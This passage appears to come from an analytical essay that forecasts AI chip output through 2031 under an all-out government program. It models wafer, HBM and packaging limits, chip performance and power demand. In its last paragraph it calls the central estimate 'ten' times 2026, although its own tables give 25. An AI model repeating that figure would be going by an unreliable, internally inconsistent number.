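A speed-up of 2 to 3 times looks defensible for new fabs, but 10 times does not unless AI also finds a different way to make chips. Larger speed-ups may be possible in research. AI might have shortened the search for a better penicillin strain and process far more than it would have shortened the construction of Pfizer's plant. For AI compute, the equivalent gains would come from better chip designs, or from chips redesigned to use less of whatever is scarce.

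### A five-year estimate for AI chips

Suppose a government decides in January 2027 to raise AI chip production as fast as possible, with no limit on money. Processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging each limit output, so output in any year is the lowest of these three limits multiplied by the improvement in performance.

Each stage gets a one-time gain from conversion, a growth rate while new plants are under construction, and another after they open:

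capacity after five years = conversion gain × (growth during the wait)^(wait) × (growth afterward)^(5 − wait).

| Stage | Conversion gain | Yearly growth during the wait | Wait | Yearly growth afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 1.7 | 1.25 | 2 years | 1.3 |
| HBM | 2.0 | 1.125 | 2 years | 1.3 |
| Packaging | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1 year | 1.5 |

The conversion gains assume that nearly all the wafers and memory now going into phones, PCs and other consumer devices are diverted to AI. That is an extreme assumption, although the market is already moving that way. The 1.25 figure is roughly the growth in EUV capacity that ASML's plans allow, and the 1.125 figure is the middle of TrendForce's estimate for memory. The two-year wait is about the shortest time in which a new fab could start selling chips.

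The growth factor of 1.3 is a judgment. To increase the number of EUV machines by 30% in 2029, ASML would have to deliver about 160, compared with the 110 or so it is considering for 2028. Faster machines and upgrades could make up some of the difference. Memory gets the same rate because memory production depends on the same machines.

The estimate multiplies performance by 1.35 a year, the factor that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives for more efficient chips. Packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold in 2026, and multiplying the two factors gives about 2.6, close to the actual growth of AI compute. The table spreads the gain from conversion over the first two years and sets 2026 equal to 1.

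| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| HBM | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Packaging | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Performance | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| AI compute sold | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 14 | 25 |

Yearly sales of AI compute would grow about 25-fold from 2026 to 2031, or 1.9-fold a year on average. Packaging limits output for the first two years and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) after that, with processor wafers nearly as limiting. The stages are close enough that a modest error in any row could change their order.

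Simpler methods give much larger numbers.

| Method | AI compute sold in 2031, relative to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fighter acceleration of 2.24 on top of current growth | 5,500 |
| Fighter multiplier of 2.8 from the first day | 170 |
| Current growth of 2.5 | 98 |
| Stage-by-stage estimate | 25 |

The first of these would require a physically absurd amount of power. Even if chips kept becoming 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, those sold in 2031 alone would need about 36,000 gigawatts, some 70 times the average output of all American power plants. Denain and Rivière never made this calculation, and their own adjustments would rule it out. The fighter multiplier is also too high for a five-year period, since fighter output grew only about 22-fold in the four years to 1944.

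The stage-by-stage estimate falls below the current trend even though it assumes a crash program. Part of today's growth comes from diverting wafers and memory from other products, and that source would be used up within two years.

The result depends most on how fast the wafer and memory stages grow once new plants open, and on how fast performance improves.

| Yearly growth after new plants open | Performance × 1.2 a year | Performance × 1.35 a year | Performance × 1.5 a year |
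|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 10 | 17 | 29 |
| 1.3 | 14 | 25 | 42 |
| 1.5 | 19 | 34 | 58 |

The bottom row would require about 270 EUV machines in 2029, which is hard to believe without a large change at ASML and its suppliers. None of the nine combinations reaches the current trend, which is a reason to doubt that 2.5-fold growth can last five more years. But the estimate could be too low. Berg and Ho's forecast proved too low within 18 months, and analysts in 2025 also underestimated TSMC's packaging capacity. Designers may also find ways to use less memory per unit of computing power.

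A shortage of power could limit how many of the chips run. If 70% of the chips made over five years in the central estimate went to the United States, they would need about 370 gigawatts. The earlier estimate was that American developers could supply 127 to 270 gigawatts in five years without emergency powers. A government would have to speed up power plant construction as well, or let more of the chips go abroad.

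The effect of AI-run production on the estimate depends heavily on what it speeds up. Cutting the two-year waits for wafers and memory to one year would raise output in 2031 by only 9%, because the new plants would still grow at the same rate afterward. If everything ran twice as fast, including ASML's expansion and the design of new chips, output would reach about 415 times its 2026 level in five years instead of the ten in the central estimate. Forecasts of a very fast ramp therefore depend on AI doing more than planning and building fabs quickly. It would also have to expand the supply of mirrors, lasers and skilled technicians much faster than ASML and its suppliers now expect.
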